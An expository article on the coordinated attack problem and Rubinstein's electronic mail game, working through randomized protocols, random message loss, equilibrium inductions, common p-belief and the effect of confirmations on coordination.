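Varghese and Lynch (1992), in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, studied the worst case. They imagined an adversary who decides in advance which generals are willing to attack and which messages will arrive. The adversary knows the protocol but cannot read the messages or see the result of any coin toss. They kept the validity and termination requirements but weakened agreement, requiring only that the probability that just one general attacks is at most some number d, whatever the adversary does.

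As Kuhn (2015), in *Distributed Systems*, notes, it is enough for one of the two generals to toss coins. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first round, A picks a whole number from 1 to R at random. This is the key, and he includes it in every message.
2. Both generals start at level 0, and each includes his current level in his messages. A general who learns that the other has reached level k moves up to level k + 1, unless he is already at that level or above.
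3. After round R, a general attacks if he knows that both are willing and his level is at least as high as the key. Otherwise he stays in camp.

A general can reach level 1 only by hearing from the other, so by then he knows whether the other is willing. By level 1, B also knows the key. If either general is unwilling, neither attacks. If every message arrives, both generals go up one level per round and finish at level R, which is high enough for any key. The algorithm therefore always satisfies validity.

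The generals' levels can never differ by more than one, because each general can reach level k + 1 only after the other has reached level k. They disagree only if their levels differ and the key equals the higher one. The table shows this for two willing generals and three rounds, where A1 is A's message in round 1, B1 is B's, and so on.

| Messages that arrive | A's level | B's level | Key is 1 | Key is 2 | Key is 3 |
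|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Neither attacks | Neither attacks | Neither attacks |
| A1 | 0 | 1 | **B attacks alone** | Neither attacks | Neither attacks |
| A1, B1 | 1 | 1 | Both attack | Neither attacks | Neither attacks |
| A1, B1, A2 | 1 | 2 | Both attack | **B attacks alone** | Neither attacks |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | 2 | 2 | Both attack | Both attack | Neither attacks |
| A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 | 2 | 3 | Both attack | Both attack | **B attacks alone** |
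| All six | 3 | 3 | Both attack | Both attack | Both attack |

In each row, at most one key leads to disagreement. The adversary can make the levels unequal but has to guess the key, so he succeeds with probability 1/3, or 1/R in general. The key must therefore stay secret. An adversary who knew the key was 2 could let through only A1, B1 and A2, and B would be certain to attack alone.

The rows form the same kind of chain that the impossibility proof used. The adversary can work out where along the chain agreement fails if the protocol is deterministic, but he cannot predict this when it depends on the random key.

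### What the levels measure

In a June 2026 preprint, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the levels correspond exactly to levels of mutual knowledge. A general at level 1 knows what both generals want. At level 2 he knows that both know this, and at level 3 he knows that both know that both know it. At any level n, a general knows that the generals' wishes are mutual knowledge of level n − 1, but does not know that they are mutual knowledge of level n.

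The algorithm chooses a depth of mutual knowledge at random, and each general attacks if he has reached it. No finite depth guarantees agreement, but each additional level a general reaches raises the probability that he attacks by 1/R. In larger groups, a general's level is one more than the lowest level among the others, according to his latest news of each.

### Why the adversary can always achieve 1/R

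Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can reduce the worst-case probability of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), which is slightly lower than the 1/R their algorithm achieves. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum claim to raise this limit to 1/R, which would make the algorithm the best possible.

The case R = 1, in which each general sends one message, is easy to check by hand. Suppose both generals are willing to attack. A general who hears nothing must stay in camp, because the other may be unwilling. A general who hears that the other is willing must attack, because both messages may have arrived, in which case validity requires both to attack. The adversary can therefore cause disagreement with certainty by delivering only A's message, so that B attacks and A stays in camp. Tossing coins cannot help, because validity fixes what each general does. The older limit would have allowed a probability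 of disagreement of 1/2.

For more rounds, suppose again that both generals are willing, and consider a night on which every message arrives up to the end of round i and none arrives after that. We can show that each general attacks with probability at most i × d:

- If i = 0, neither general hears anything, so both stay in camp and the probability is 0.
- Now suppose that the claim holds for i, and let one more message arrive, the one A sends in round i + 1. A has seen the same things as before, so he still attacks with probability at most i × d. The two generals' probabilities of attacking cannot differ by more than d, since otherwise they would disagree with probability greater than d. So B attacks with probability at most (i + 1) × d.
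- If B's message in round i + 1 arrives too, B cannot tell, and his probability stays the same. Exchanging the roles of A and B gives the same limit for A.

When i = R, every message has arrived and both generals must attack with probability 1. So R × d is at least 1, and d is at least 1/R.

The preprint's list of cases needs a small correction. In it, one general stops receiving messages while the other continues to receive them, which would let the second general tell some of the cases apart. The argument works if all later messages fail, as they do here, so the claimed limit appears to be right. It applies to groups of any size, because the argument involves only two members.

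The generals can make disagreement rarer by attacking less often. With three rounds, A could draw the key from 1 to 300 instead of 1 to 3. The adversary would cause disagreement with probability 1/300, but the generals would attack with probability only 1/100 even if every message arrived. By the argument above, the worst-case probability of disagreement is at least 1/R times the probability that they attack when every message arrives. This is the tradeoff in Varghese and Lynch's title, where safety means avoiding disagreement and liveness means attacking.

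### Random losses

In *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2025) assume that messages fail at random, instead of letting an adversary choose which ones fail. Each message fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and both generals know ε. Their protocols are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the channel.

They also use a different validity requirement. If both generals want the same thing, both must do it, even if no message arrives. If they want different things, they may do either, as long as both do the same thing. A general who hears nothing must therefore follow his own wish, since the other general may share it. The generals can disagree only when their wishes differ.

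Suppose A is unwilling, B is willing, and they have one round. A protocol only has to determine whether each keeps to his own wish or switches when he hears that the other wants the opposite.

| Rule | When they disagree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their own wish | Always | 1 |
| Only B switches | A's message fails | ε |
| Only A switches | B's message fails | ε |
| Both switch | Both messages arrive, or neither does | (1 − ε)² + ε² |

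It is best for only one general to switch if ε is less than 1/2, and for both to switch if it is more. When both switch and both messages arrive, the generals exchange positions and still disagree. But on a very poor channel, any message that arrives is probably the only one. The general who receives it adopts the other's wish while the other keeps it, so they agree whichever message arrived.

With R rounds, the generals repeat the better rule, and each treats his position at the end of one round as his wish in the next. Once they agree, no message can make either of them switch, so they disagree at the end only if every round leaves them in disagreement. This has probability equal to the smaller of ε and (1 − ε)² + ε², raised to the power R. At ε = 0.1, three rounds give 0.1³ = 0.001. At ε = 0.8, three rounds give 0.512 if only one general may switch, but 0.314 if both may.

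Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better. They draw a graph with a point for everything each general might have seen. Each possible course of events is a line joining what A saw to what B saw. The protocol assigns a decision to every point. The probability of disagreement is the total probability of the lines whose ends have different decisions.

Before the first round there is one line. Each round replaces every line with four new ones. One joins the same two points as the old line and stands for the case in which both messages fail. The other three form a path between those points and stand for the cases in which only one message arrives, both arrive, and only the other arrives. If the two points have different decisions, the generals disagree on the direct line and on at least one line of the path. The direct line has a share ε² of the old line's probability, and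 each line on the path has a share of either ε(1 − ε) or (1 − ε)². The lines on which they disagree therefore have a combined share of at least the smaller of ε and (1 − ε)² + ε², so no round can reduce the probability of disagreement to less than this fraction of its previous value.

The direct line disappears if at least one of the two messages is certain to arrive in each round. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that the generals can then keep the probability of disagreement to at most 1/3ᴿ, whatever the value of ε. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that an adversary who must let at least one message through per round can still cause disagreement, but the limit they find on its probability is only a constant multiple of 1/3ᴿ. He cannot block everything after a chosen round, so a chain from silence to full delivery needs a number of cases that grows like 3ᴿ.

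### Larger groups

*Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, August 2026) extended these results to groups in which every message reaches either all the other members or none. Three generals with one round of messages can use either of two good rules. Under one, a general stays in camp if he knows that anyone is unwilling. In the worst case only one general is unwilling, and the group disagrees if his message fails, which happens with probability ε.

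Under the other rule, called "courteous", a general follows the majority of the wishes he knows, including his own, and does the opposite of what he wants if there is a tie. The probability of disagreement is then at most 2ε(1 − ε)² + ε³. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.163, compared with 0.1 under the first rule, so the courteous rule is worse. At ε = 0.5 it is better, with 0.375 compared with 0.5. The two rules are equally good at ε = 1/3, and Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum prove that no one-round rule for three generals beats the better of the two.

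Two generals can do no better than to repeat the best one-round rule, but three can. At ε = 0.1, repeating the first rule for two rounds leaves a probability of disagreement of 0.01, because a lone unwilling general has two chances to be heard. An algorithm called "sweep" reduces this to 0.001. In the first round, only the unwilling generals send messages, and anyone who hears one becomes unwilling. In the second, only those who are still willing send messages, and anyone who hears one becomes willing. One successful message brings everyone into agreement, so the group disagrees only if all three messages fail. If n generals run the algorithm r times, they use at most r × n messages in 2r rounds and disagree with probability εʳⁿ, the lowest possible for that number of messages. The lowest possible for a given number of rounds is still unknown in general.

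Large groups can do even better if each copy of a message succeeds or fails independently, because their members can relay messages. In their 2025 paper, Fraigniaud and colleagues describe a two-round algorithm in which every willing general tells everyone that he is willing, and everyone who hears this passes it on. Anyone who has heard it by the end attacks. A general can miss the news only if every route to him fails, direct or relayed. For ten generals and ε = 0.1, their formula puts the probability of disagreement below one in a million. Adding members does not help against an adversary who can block every route.

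### Why the two limits are so far apart

The table compares the lowest achievable probabilities of disagreement for two generals.

| Rounds | An adversary chooses which messages fail | Each message fails with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.0000000001 |

To get down to 0.001 against an adversary, the generals would need 1,000 rounds.

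Only a small part of the difference comes from the two validity requirements. Suppose that messages fail at random but the generals keep the original requirement, under which neither may attack if either is unwilling. Each willing general could attack if he hears at least once in three rounds that the other is willing too. If both are willing, they disagree only when all three messages in one direction fail and at least one in the other direction arrives. At ε = 0.1 the probability of this is about 0.002, twice the figure in the table but still far below 1/3.

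Suppose each general had to follow his own wish if he received no messages. An adversary could then make one general willing to attack and the other unwilling, and block every message. The generals would be certain to disagree, however many rounds they had.

The two limits also depend on different assumptions about chance. Varghese and Lynch's probability comes from A's random choice of key, so it holds for any pattern of losses that does not depend on the key. The probabilities for random loss assume that messages fail independently. Suppose a storm stops every messenger on one night in a hundred. If the generals' wishes differ, they will disagree on every such night under the rules that Fraigniaud and colleagues describe, so no number of rounds can bring the overall probability of disagreement below 0.01. With a random key, neither general would attack during the storm, so they would agree.

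All these figures assume that the generals are programs that follow their protocol whatever it requires. With three rounds and a key of 3, a general at level 3 must attack even though the other may be at level 2 and stay in camp. But a general who weighs his own gains and losses might decide that the risk is too great, and the calculated probabilities would then no longer apply.

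## The electronic mail game

Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that agents who weigh the risks for themselves, instead of following a protocol, may never act together, no matter how rarely the channel fails.

### The rules

A fair coin toss puts agents A and B in either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, each gains 1 if both take the joint action, and an agent who takes it alone loses 2. In the bad state, anyone who takes the joint action loses 2, whatever the other does. The safe action always pays 0. So M = 1 and L = 2, as in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017). A's payoff comes first in each pair.

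| A's action | B's action | Payoffs in the good state | Payoffs in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Joint | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| Joint | Safe | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Safe | Joint | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Safe | Safe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, tell the same story about two generals. The enemy is either unprepared, in which case a joint attack succeeds, or prepared, in which case any attack fails. Only the first general learns which from an intelligence report.

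In Rubinstein's game, A is the informed agent and B the uninformed one. If the state is good, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message independently has a probability ε = 0.1 of failing to arrive, and the first failure ends the exchange. If the state is bad, the computers send nothing. Each agent then sees on his screen how many messages his own computer has sent (his count) and chooses an action. All these rules are common knowledge.

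In the good state, the computers send ten messages on average before one fails. The table lists the first few ways the exchange can go.

| A's count | B's count | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The state is bad | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | A's first message failed | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | B's first message failed | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | A's second message failed | 0.0405 |
| 2 | 2 | B's second message failed | 0.03645 |

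The list continues without end, and each case is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. An agent sees only his own count, so he usually cannot tell which of two neighbouring cases holds. If A's count is 1, B's may be 0 or 1, and if B's count is 1, A's may be 1 or 2. The cases therefore form a chain like the one in the coordinated attack problem. As in that problem, each arrival adds one level of mutual knowledge, but here the knowledge is that the state is good.

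### What silence means

Suppose that A's computer has sent a message and received no reply. Either the message failed, which has probability ε, or it arrived and B's reply failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that A's own message failed, given that he received no reply, is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

At ε = 0.1, the probability that A's unanswered message was lost is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. It is the same whether the message was A's first or his fiftieth, and the same is true for B once his computer has sent a message. The probability is always more than a half, because the reply can only be lost if the original message arrived first.

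A more reliable channel barely changes this probability. If only one message in a million fails, A will rarely go without a reply to any particular message. But when he does, he must still consider it slightly more likely than not that his own message failed, rather than B's reply. Every exchange in the good state ends with a failure, so A always ends up in this position.

### The induction

If A's count is 0, he knows that the state is bad and plays safe, since the joint action would cost him 2.

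If B's count is 0, either the state is bad or A's first message failed. These cases have probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, so B gives them 10/11 and 1/11. In the first case, the joint action would cost him 2. In the second, the most he could hope for is that A takes the joint action too, which would pay him 1. His expected payoff from the joint action is therefore at best

(10/11 × −2) + (1/11 × 1) = −19/11,

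or about −1.73. Playing safe pays 0, so B plays safe.

Now suppose A's count is 1. He knows that the state is good, but gives a probability of 10/19 to his message having failed. In that case B's count is 0, and A has just worked out that B will then play safe. Even if B were certain to take the joint action in the other case, A could expect only

(10/19 × −2) + (9/19 × 1) = −11/19,

or about −0.58. So A plays safe as well, although he knows that the joint action would pay if both took it.

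If B's count is 1, he too knows that the state is good. He assigns probability 10/19 to his confirmation having failed to arrive, in which case A's count is 1 and A plays safe. By the same calculation as A's, B also plays safe. The same argument then applies to A with a count of 2, and so on for every higher count.

| Agent and count | Case in which the other plays safe | Its probability | Best expected payoff from the joint action |
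|---|---|---|---|
| B, 0 | A's count is 0 | 10/11 | −19/11 |
| A, 1 | B's count is 0 | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| B, 1 | A's count is 1 | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| A, 2 | B's count is 1 | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| B, 2 | A's count is 2 | 10/19 | −11/19 |

This is hard to accept when the counts are high. If both are 50, each agent knows that the state is good, knows that the other knows it, and so on through 99 levels. A is unsure only whether B's count is 49 or 50, and B would know that the state is good in either case. But B would play safe at 49 for fear that A's count was also 49, A would play safe at 49 for fear that B's was 48, and so on down to the case in which B has heard nothing. That is the only case in which anyone doubts that the state is good. At every higher count, an agent plays safe because of what he expects the other to do.

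### The theorem and Rubinstein's own version

A strategy in this game is a rule that gives an action for each possible count. In Lederman's statement of the theorem, each agent's only rationalizable strategy is to play safe at every count. A strategy is rationalizable if an agent could play it when it is common knowledge that both agents are rational. Lederman rejects the assumption that they have this common knowledge.

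Rubinstein's payoffs differ from these in the bad state, where each agent gets M if both play safe and 0 if both take the joint action. He also makes the good state less likely than the bad one, instead of equally likely, and assumes that L is greater than M.

The first difference allows a second equilibrium, in which both agents take the joint action whatever their counts. If B always takes it, A gets 0 from either action in the bad state and gains M by joining in when the state is good. Rubinstein's theorem is therefore restricted to equilibria in which the informed agent plays safe in the bad state. Exactly one such equilibrium exists, and in it both agents play safe at every count. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, point out that the second equilibrium disappears if both agents lose something by taking the joint action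 together in the bad state. In the version used here they lose 2, so the restriction is unnecessary.

The exact numbers do not matter much. In *Rubinstein's Proof*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through the induction with a gain of 2, a loss of 4 and a probability of 0.49 that the state is good. After the first step, an agent's best expected payoff from the joint action is below −1 at every ε. If the gain and loss are halved, it is below −0.5.

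### The jump at zero

If ε is exactly 0, A's first message is certain to arrive, so the state is common knowledge. It is then an equilibrium for the agents to take the joint action whenever the state is good, and each expects a payoff of 0.5 before the coin toss. For any positive ε, this is no longer an equilibrium and each gets 0. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) notes that the equilibrium payoffs therefore do not converge to those under common knowledge as ε goes to 0.

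Agents who followed a protocol would see no such jump. Suppose A always takes the joint action in the good state and B takes it if he receives at least one message. In the good state, they then act together with probability 1 − ε, and A acts alone with probability ε. The table compares their expected payoffs before the coin toss with those of agents who choose for themselves.

| ε | Following the protocol: A | Following the protocol: B | Choosing for themselves: each agent's best equilibrium payoff |
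|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.4985 | 0.4995 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rubinstein's subtitle describes the agents' situation after a long exchange as "almost common knowledge". Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, notes that whether the result is surprising depends on whether one accepts this description. Rubinstein found it intuitive that high message counts are close to common knowledge. But a small positive ε may be quite different from ε = 0, because for every positive ε there are infinitely many possible cases, which the agents can only partly tell apart. At ε = 0 there are only two cases, and both agents know which one they are in.

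The figure of 1/(2 − ε) supports this second view. As ε shrinks towards 0, the doubt an agent has when the messages stop approaches one half, and it vanishes only when ε is exactly 0. The agents' knowledge of each other changes abruptly at the same point as their behaviour, so it seems misleading to say that a tiny change in their information has a large effect.

Economists still build on the result. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) considers agents in a network who each observe everything within a certain distance. As this distance grows, each agent's information becomes arbitrarily precise, but the agents may still fail to coordinate, because coordination also depends on what they believe about one another's beliefs.

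### How large the loss has to be

The induction works only if acting alone is costly enough compared with the gain from acting together. At every step after the first, an agent's best expected payoff from the joint action is

[M(1 − ε) − L] / (2 − ε).

This is negative exactly when the loss L is greater than M(1 − ε), which is 0.9 when M = 1 and ε = 0.1.

If L is at least as large as M, the condition holds at every positive ε, so improving the channel cannot help unless it becomes perfect. If L is slightly smaller than M, a smaller improvement may be enough. For example, with L = 0.95, the agents always play safe at ε = 0.1 but can coordinate at ε = 0.01, where L would have to exceed 0.99 for them to always play safe. As ε approaches 0, the condition reduces to whether playing safe is the better action when the other agent is equally likely to take either action, a property called risk dominance.

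#### A smaller loss

Suppose acting alone costs only 0.5, and everything else is as before. In one equilibrium, A takes the joint action whenever the state is good, and B takes it whenever he has received a message:

- If B has heard nothing, the joint action has an expected payoff of (10/11 × −0.5) + (1/11 × 1) = −4/11, so he plays safe.
- If A's count is 1, his expected payoff is (10/19 × −0.5) + (9/19 × 1) = 4/19, so he takes the joint action without a confirmation.
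- If B has received a message, he knows that the state is good and that A will take the joint action, so he does too.
- If A's count is 2 or more, he knows that B has received a message and will join him.

In the good state, they now act together with probability 0.9, and A acts alone with probability 0.1.

Always playing safe is still an equilibrium, since neither agent wants to act alone. But there is no equilibrium between that and acting as early as possible, at least if the agents do not choose at random. Suppose B would take the joint action only after receiving ten messages. A would then take it with a count of 10, because a 9/19 chance of B joining in is enough. For the same reason, B would take it with a count of 9, and then so would A. The reasoning that led the agents to play safe at ever higher counts now leads them to act at ever lower ones, until A acts without waiting for any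 confirmation and B acts on the first message.

#### How likely the bad state has to be

The first step of the induction needs a separate condition to ensure that B plays safe when he hears nothing. He certainly does so if Lq > M(1 − q)ε, where q is the probability of the bad state. With L = 2, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the condition holds when q is above about 0.048, so a fair coin (q = 0.5) easily satisfies it.

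If q were only 0.02, B would think a message had probably failed if he heard nothing. He would then be willing to take the joint action without a message, provided that A took it whenever the state was good, and they would always act together in the good state. But if ε fell to 0.01, hearing nothing would be stronger evidence of the bad state. B would then play safe when he heard nothing, the induction would begin, and the agents would never act together. Morris and Shin similarly find that, however unlikely the bad state is, no attack occurs if the channel is sufficiently reliable.

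#### Other evidence that a message arrived

The 10/19 calculation also assumes that an agent's only evidence is the lack of a reply. Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out that a general may know more. He might see his messenger cross the first valley safely, or see someone enter the other camp.

In their version of the game, each agent receives a second signal that usually shows how many messages the other has received but is sometimes one too high. Always playing safe is still an equilibrium. But if the signal is accurate enough, there are also equilibria in which both take the joint action after a long enough exchange. In one kind, A relies mainly on the messages he has received, and B relies mainly on his signal about how many A has received. This makes each agent's behaviour easier for the other to predict than if both relied on the same kind of evidence.

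### The difference from coordinated attack

Unlike the generals in the coordinated attack problem, the agents in the electronic mail game do not require certainty. With M = 1 and L = 2, A should take the joint action in the good state if he is more than two-thirds confident that B will take it too. Before the exchange begins, he can be 90 per cent confident that his first message will arrive.

Morris and Shin show that this is enough if the generals can rely on each other to obey orders. If the channel is reliable enough, the best orders are for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and for B to attack if he receives at least one message. When A learns that the enemy is unprepared, he expects to gain (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −2) = 0.7 from following these orders.

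But the generals decide after the exchange. A receives a confirmation with probability 0.81 and is then happy to attack. If he receives none, which happens with probability 0.19, his confidence that B has the message drops to 9/19, or 47 per cent. He then expects to lose 11/19 by attacking, so he will want to disobey.

B can foresee this. If he has received one message and nothing since, he believes there is a 10/19 probability that A has not received his confirmation and so will stay in camp. B therefore disobeys too. Ordering both generals to wait for more messages would not help, because whoever was the first to attack under the new orders would face the same odds.

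The impossibility proof for coordinated attack gets from each case to the next by requiring that the generals always do the same thing. In the electronic mail game, the agents may act differently, and the argument gets from each case to the next because each agent prefers the safe action to the risky one, given the odds. Failure in this game therefore depends on the payoffs and on how the agents communicate, which makes it less general than failure in the coordinated attack problem. For example, removing the confirmations can make coordination possible again.

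According to Morris and Shin, the result requires that the generals cannot commit in advance to following their orders and that their interests conflict. If only one division is going to attack, each general would prefer that it be the other's.

Removing the conflict is enough to make the orders workable. Suppose that when one general attacks an unprepared enemy alone, the one who stays in camp also loses 2. A general who attacks without a confirmation still expects −11/19. But B will attack if he has the message, so A would expect 9/19 × −2 = −18/19 from staying in camp. A now does better by attacking, even though he is more likely than not to be alone. B stays in camp if he hears nothing and attacks if he hears anything, as his orders require.

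#### Uncertain delays

The generals' incentive to attack can also disappear on a channel that never loses a message. Morris and Shin return to the example of a single message that arrives either immediately or after a short fixed delay, with equal probability. The generals' clocks are not synchronised. Each general gains 1 for every second that both attack and loses 2 for every second that he attacks alone.

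Generals who followed orders could each attack when they got the news. But suppose they choose for themselves, and B plans to attack ten seconds after he receives the message. Ten seconds after sending it, A thinks B is equally likely to be attacking or still waiting. If A attacked then, he would lose an average of half a point per second until the possible delay in delivery had passed, so he waits that much longer.

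B cannot tell how long the message took, so he does not know exactly when A will start. He waits until he is sure that A is attacking, which makes him start later than he had planned. A must then put off his own attack again. No pair of starting times satisfies both generals, so in the only equilibrium neither ever attacks.

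## Why extra confirmations can prevent coordination

The agents in the electronic mail game can act together if their computers stop confirming messages. Suppose A's computer sends B one message when the state is good, and B's computer never replies. A takes the joint action whenever the state is good, and B takes it if the message arrives. Morris and Shin show that if the channel is reliable enough, both agents will want to follow this plan.

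If B receives the message, he knows that the state is good and that A will act, so he acts too. If he hears nothing, he plays safe, as before. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, A expects 0.7 from the joint action when the state is good, the same as under the generals' orders, whereas both agents got 0 with endless confirmations.

The one-message plan works because A never expects a reply, so he learns nothing from silence. His confidence that B has the message stays at 90 per cent, well above the two-thirds he needs to act. If a reply were due and didn't come, his confidence would fall to 47 per cent. In general, A is willing to act on the one-message plan if ε is less than M/(M + L), which is one-third here.

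Never acting is still an equilibrium, since neither agent wants to act alone. Removing the confirmations makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it.

### Common p-belief

The number of levels of mutual knowledge does not measure how close agents are to common knowledge. After a single message arrives, B knows that the state is good, but A does not know that B knows. In Rubinstein's game, the agents still play safe when both message counts are 50, even though they have 99 levels of mutual knowledge.

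In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), Monderer and Samet introduced a better measure, common p-belief, which replaces "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common 0.9-belief, for example, if each agent is at least 90 per cent confident of it, at least 90 per cent confident that everyone is that confident, and so on through every level. Common 1-belief is equivalent to common knowledge in standard models.

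We can check all these levels at once by finding an event F such that, whenever F happens, everyone gives a probability of at least p both to F and to the fact in question. The fact is then common p-belief whenever F happens. In the one-message plan, F is the arrival of the message. When it arrives, B is certain that it did, A gives this a probability of 0.9, and both know that the state is good. So the good state is common 0.9-belief when the message arrives.

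A's doubt does not grow from level to level, because at every level it is about the same event, the arrival of the message. B has all the beliefs that the definition requires of him if the message arrived, and none of them if it was lost. The probabilities therefore do not multiply across levels, which would leave only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, after ten levels.

With endless confirmations, no event F does nearly as well. If F is the event that B has received at least one message, A gives it a probability of only 9/19 when his count is 1. If F started later in the chain of cases, some agent still couldn't tell its first case from the one just before it, and he too would give F a probability of 9/19. F also can't include every case in which the state is good, because B gives the good state a probability of only 1/11 when he has heard nothing. The good state is therefore never common p-belief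 for any p above 9/19.

For other values of ε, the limit is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is always less than one half. As the channel becomes more reliable, p approaches 1 with a single message but only 1/2 with endless confirmations.

#### What common p-belief is enough for

Monderer and Samet also show when common p-belief can replace common knowledge. An equilibrium is strict if each agent would do worse by changing only his own action. As Morris and Shin state the result, a strict equilibrium of a finite game whose payoffs are common knowledge remains one when the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1.

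In the running example, both agents acting is a strict equilibrium when the state is good, and an agent is willing to act if he is at least p = L/(M + L) = 2/3 confident that the other will. Suppose each agent acts if he is at least two-thirds confident that the good state is common 2/3-belief. He is then at least two-thirds confident that the other will act, so he is willing to act too. The agents can therefore coordinate after a single message arrives, which produces common 0.9-belief, but not with endless confirmations, which produce at most common 0.47-belief.

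This also explains how large the loss had to be for Rubinstein's induction to work. To coordinate, the agents need common L/(M + L)-belief, and endless confirmations produce common (1 − ε)/(2 − ε)-belief. The level they need is higher than the level they get exactly when L is greater than M(1 − ε), the condition found earlier. With a loss of 0.5, they need only common 1/3-belief, and the confirmations don't prevent coordination.

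How the agents communicate may hardly matter if the required p is below one half. Morris and Shin report a theorem of Kajii and Morris that applies when the agents start from the same probabilities and p is less than 1/2. If the bad state has probability q, the good state is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − q(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). Suppose again that an agent who stays in camp while the other attacks an unprepared enemy also loses 2. Each agent then needs only 40 per cent confidence to attack. If q is 0.01, the good state is common 0.4-belief with probability at least 0.97, whatever messages the agents exchange.

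#### A continuum of actions

The result about strict equilibria requires a finite number of actions. Morris and Shin imagine that the two generals, now at peace, meet every weekend on a street with an open-air bar at point 0 and a restaurant at point 1. Both prefer to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, but each general's payoff also falls by the square of the distance between the two generals. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability 0.1.

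Suppose the general with the forecast goes to 0 if it is dry and to 1 if it is wet. The other general's best reply is to hedge slightly, going to 0.1 in dry weather and 0.9 in wet. The first general's best reply to that is 0.18 and 0.82. Each adjustment reduces the gap between the two meeting places by a fifth, so in every equilibrium the generals go to the same spot whatever the weather. The equilibria are the same for any positive chance of a wrong forecast, even when the weather is common p-belief with p close to 1. Agents who must choose between attacking and staying in camp do not have this difficulty, because they cannot make small adjustments.

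### A fixed number of confirmations

Confirmations interfere less with coordination if the agents know in advance when the confirmations will stop. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher 2007) considers computers that exchange at most a fixed number of messages. If the agents act at all, each acts only after receiving every message he could receive. The table shows each agent's expected payoff when the state is good, using De Jaegher's formulas and the numbers from the running example.

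| Maximum number of messages | Who receives the last one | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | B | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 4 | A | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 10 | A | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 50 | A | 0.005 | 0.004 |

If every message arrives, the agent who receives the last one is certain that they all did. The agent who sent it is only 90 per cent confident, because he expects no reply. The good state is then common 0.9-belief, just as it is after a single message. But the chance that all the messages arrive falls from 0.9 for one message to 0.81 for two and about 0.005 for 50, and it is zero for an endless exchange.

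The agent who receives the last message also takes no risk when he acts. B therefore prefers no confirmation and A prefers one, but both do worse with three messages than with one. According to De Jaegher and Rosenkranz's *Three is a crowd* (2009), the economist John Geanakoplos concluded that the game justifies strict rules, such as the one that fighter pilots confirm each message once and do not confirm the confirmation. De Jaegher sees a similar purpose in the postal acceptance rule in contract law, which binds someone who accepts an offer by letter as soon as he posts it. If he were bound only once he learned that his letter had arrived, the parties might demand acknowledgements forever.

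### Voluntary confirmations

In Rubinstein's game, confirmations go out automatically. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) lets the agents choose whether to send them, and makes messages costly. The game then has several equilibria. In one, the agents ignore messages. In another, A sends a single message and both act if it arrives.

Longer exchanges can also be equilibria. De Jaegher explains that if B expects A to act only after receiving a confirmation, and A expects B to act only after that confirmation is itself confirmed, each has a reason to send the message the other is waiting for. When messages cost very little, any number of confirmations up to the maximum can be an equilibrium, although both agents would be better off with fewer. Binmore and Samuelson suggest that this explains why people get stuck in embarrassingly long conversations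 when they make plans.

De Jaegher argues that agents could escape this problem if they could send confirmations without having received anything, as people do when they say "OK" to something they did not hear. Suppose they normally exchange three messages before acting. A skips his first message and later sends the third, thanking B for a confirmation that B never sent. B can tell that something is wrong, but sending a message lowers A's payoff, so A would send one only if the state were good and he meant to act. B should therefore act too. If B would do so, A has no reason to send the first message, and exchanging three messages is no longer an equilibrium.

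In an exchange of five or more messages, an agent can deter false confirmations only by replying to any he detects as if nothing were wrong and then playing safe. Silence would warn the other agent, who would avoid the loss by playing safe too. But replying only lowers his own payoff, so the threat is not credible. Together, the two arguments rule out every equilibrium in which the agents sometimes act, except those with at most one confirmation.

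This is a good reason to expect short exchanges between agents who draw such inferences from each other's costly messages. It does not rule out the equilibrium in which they ignore messages, or settle whether B should confirm. Morris (2002) is more cautious, concluding in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's result "may be robust" to voluntary messages.

### Better uses of extra messages

The agents can do better by repeating the news than by confirming it. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz note that the economist Michael Chwe distinguished reconfirmation from redundancy, in which an agent sends the same message several times. If A sends three copies and expects no reply, B misses all of them with probability 0.001. In the good state, the expected payoffs are then 0.997 for A and 0.999 for B. If the three messages are instead news, a confirmation and a reconfirmation, the expected payoffs are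 only 0.57 and 0.73.

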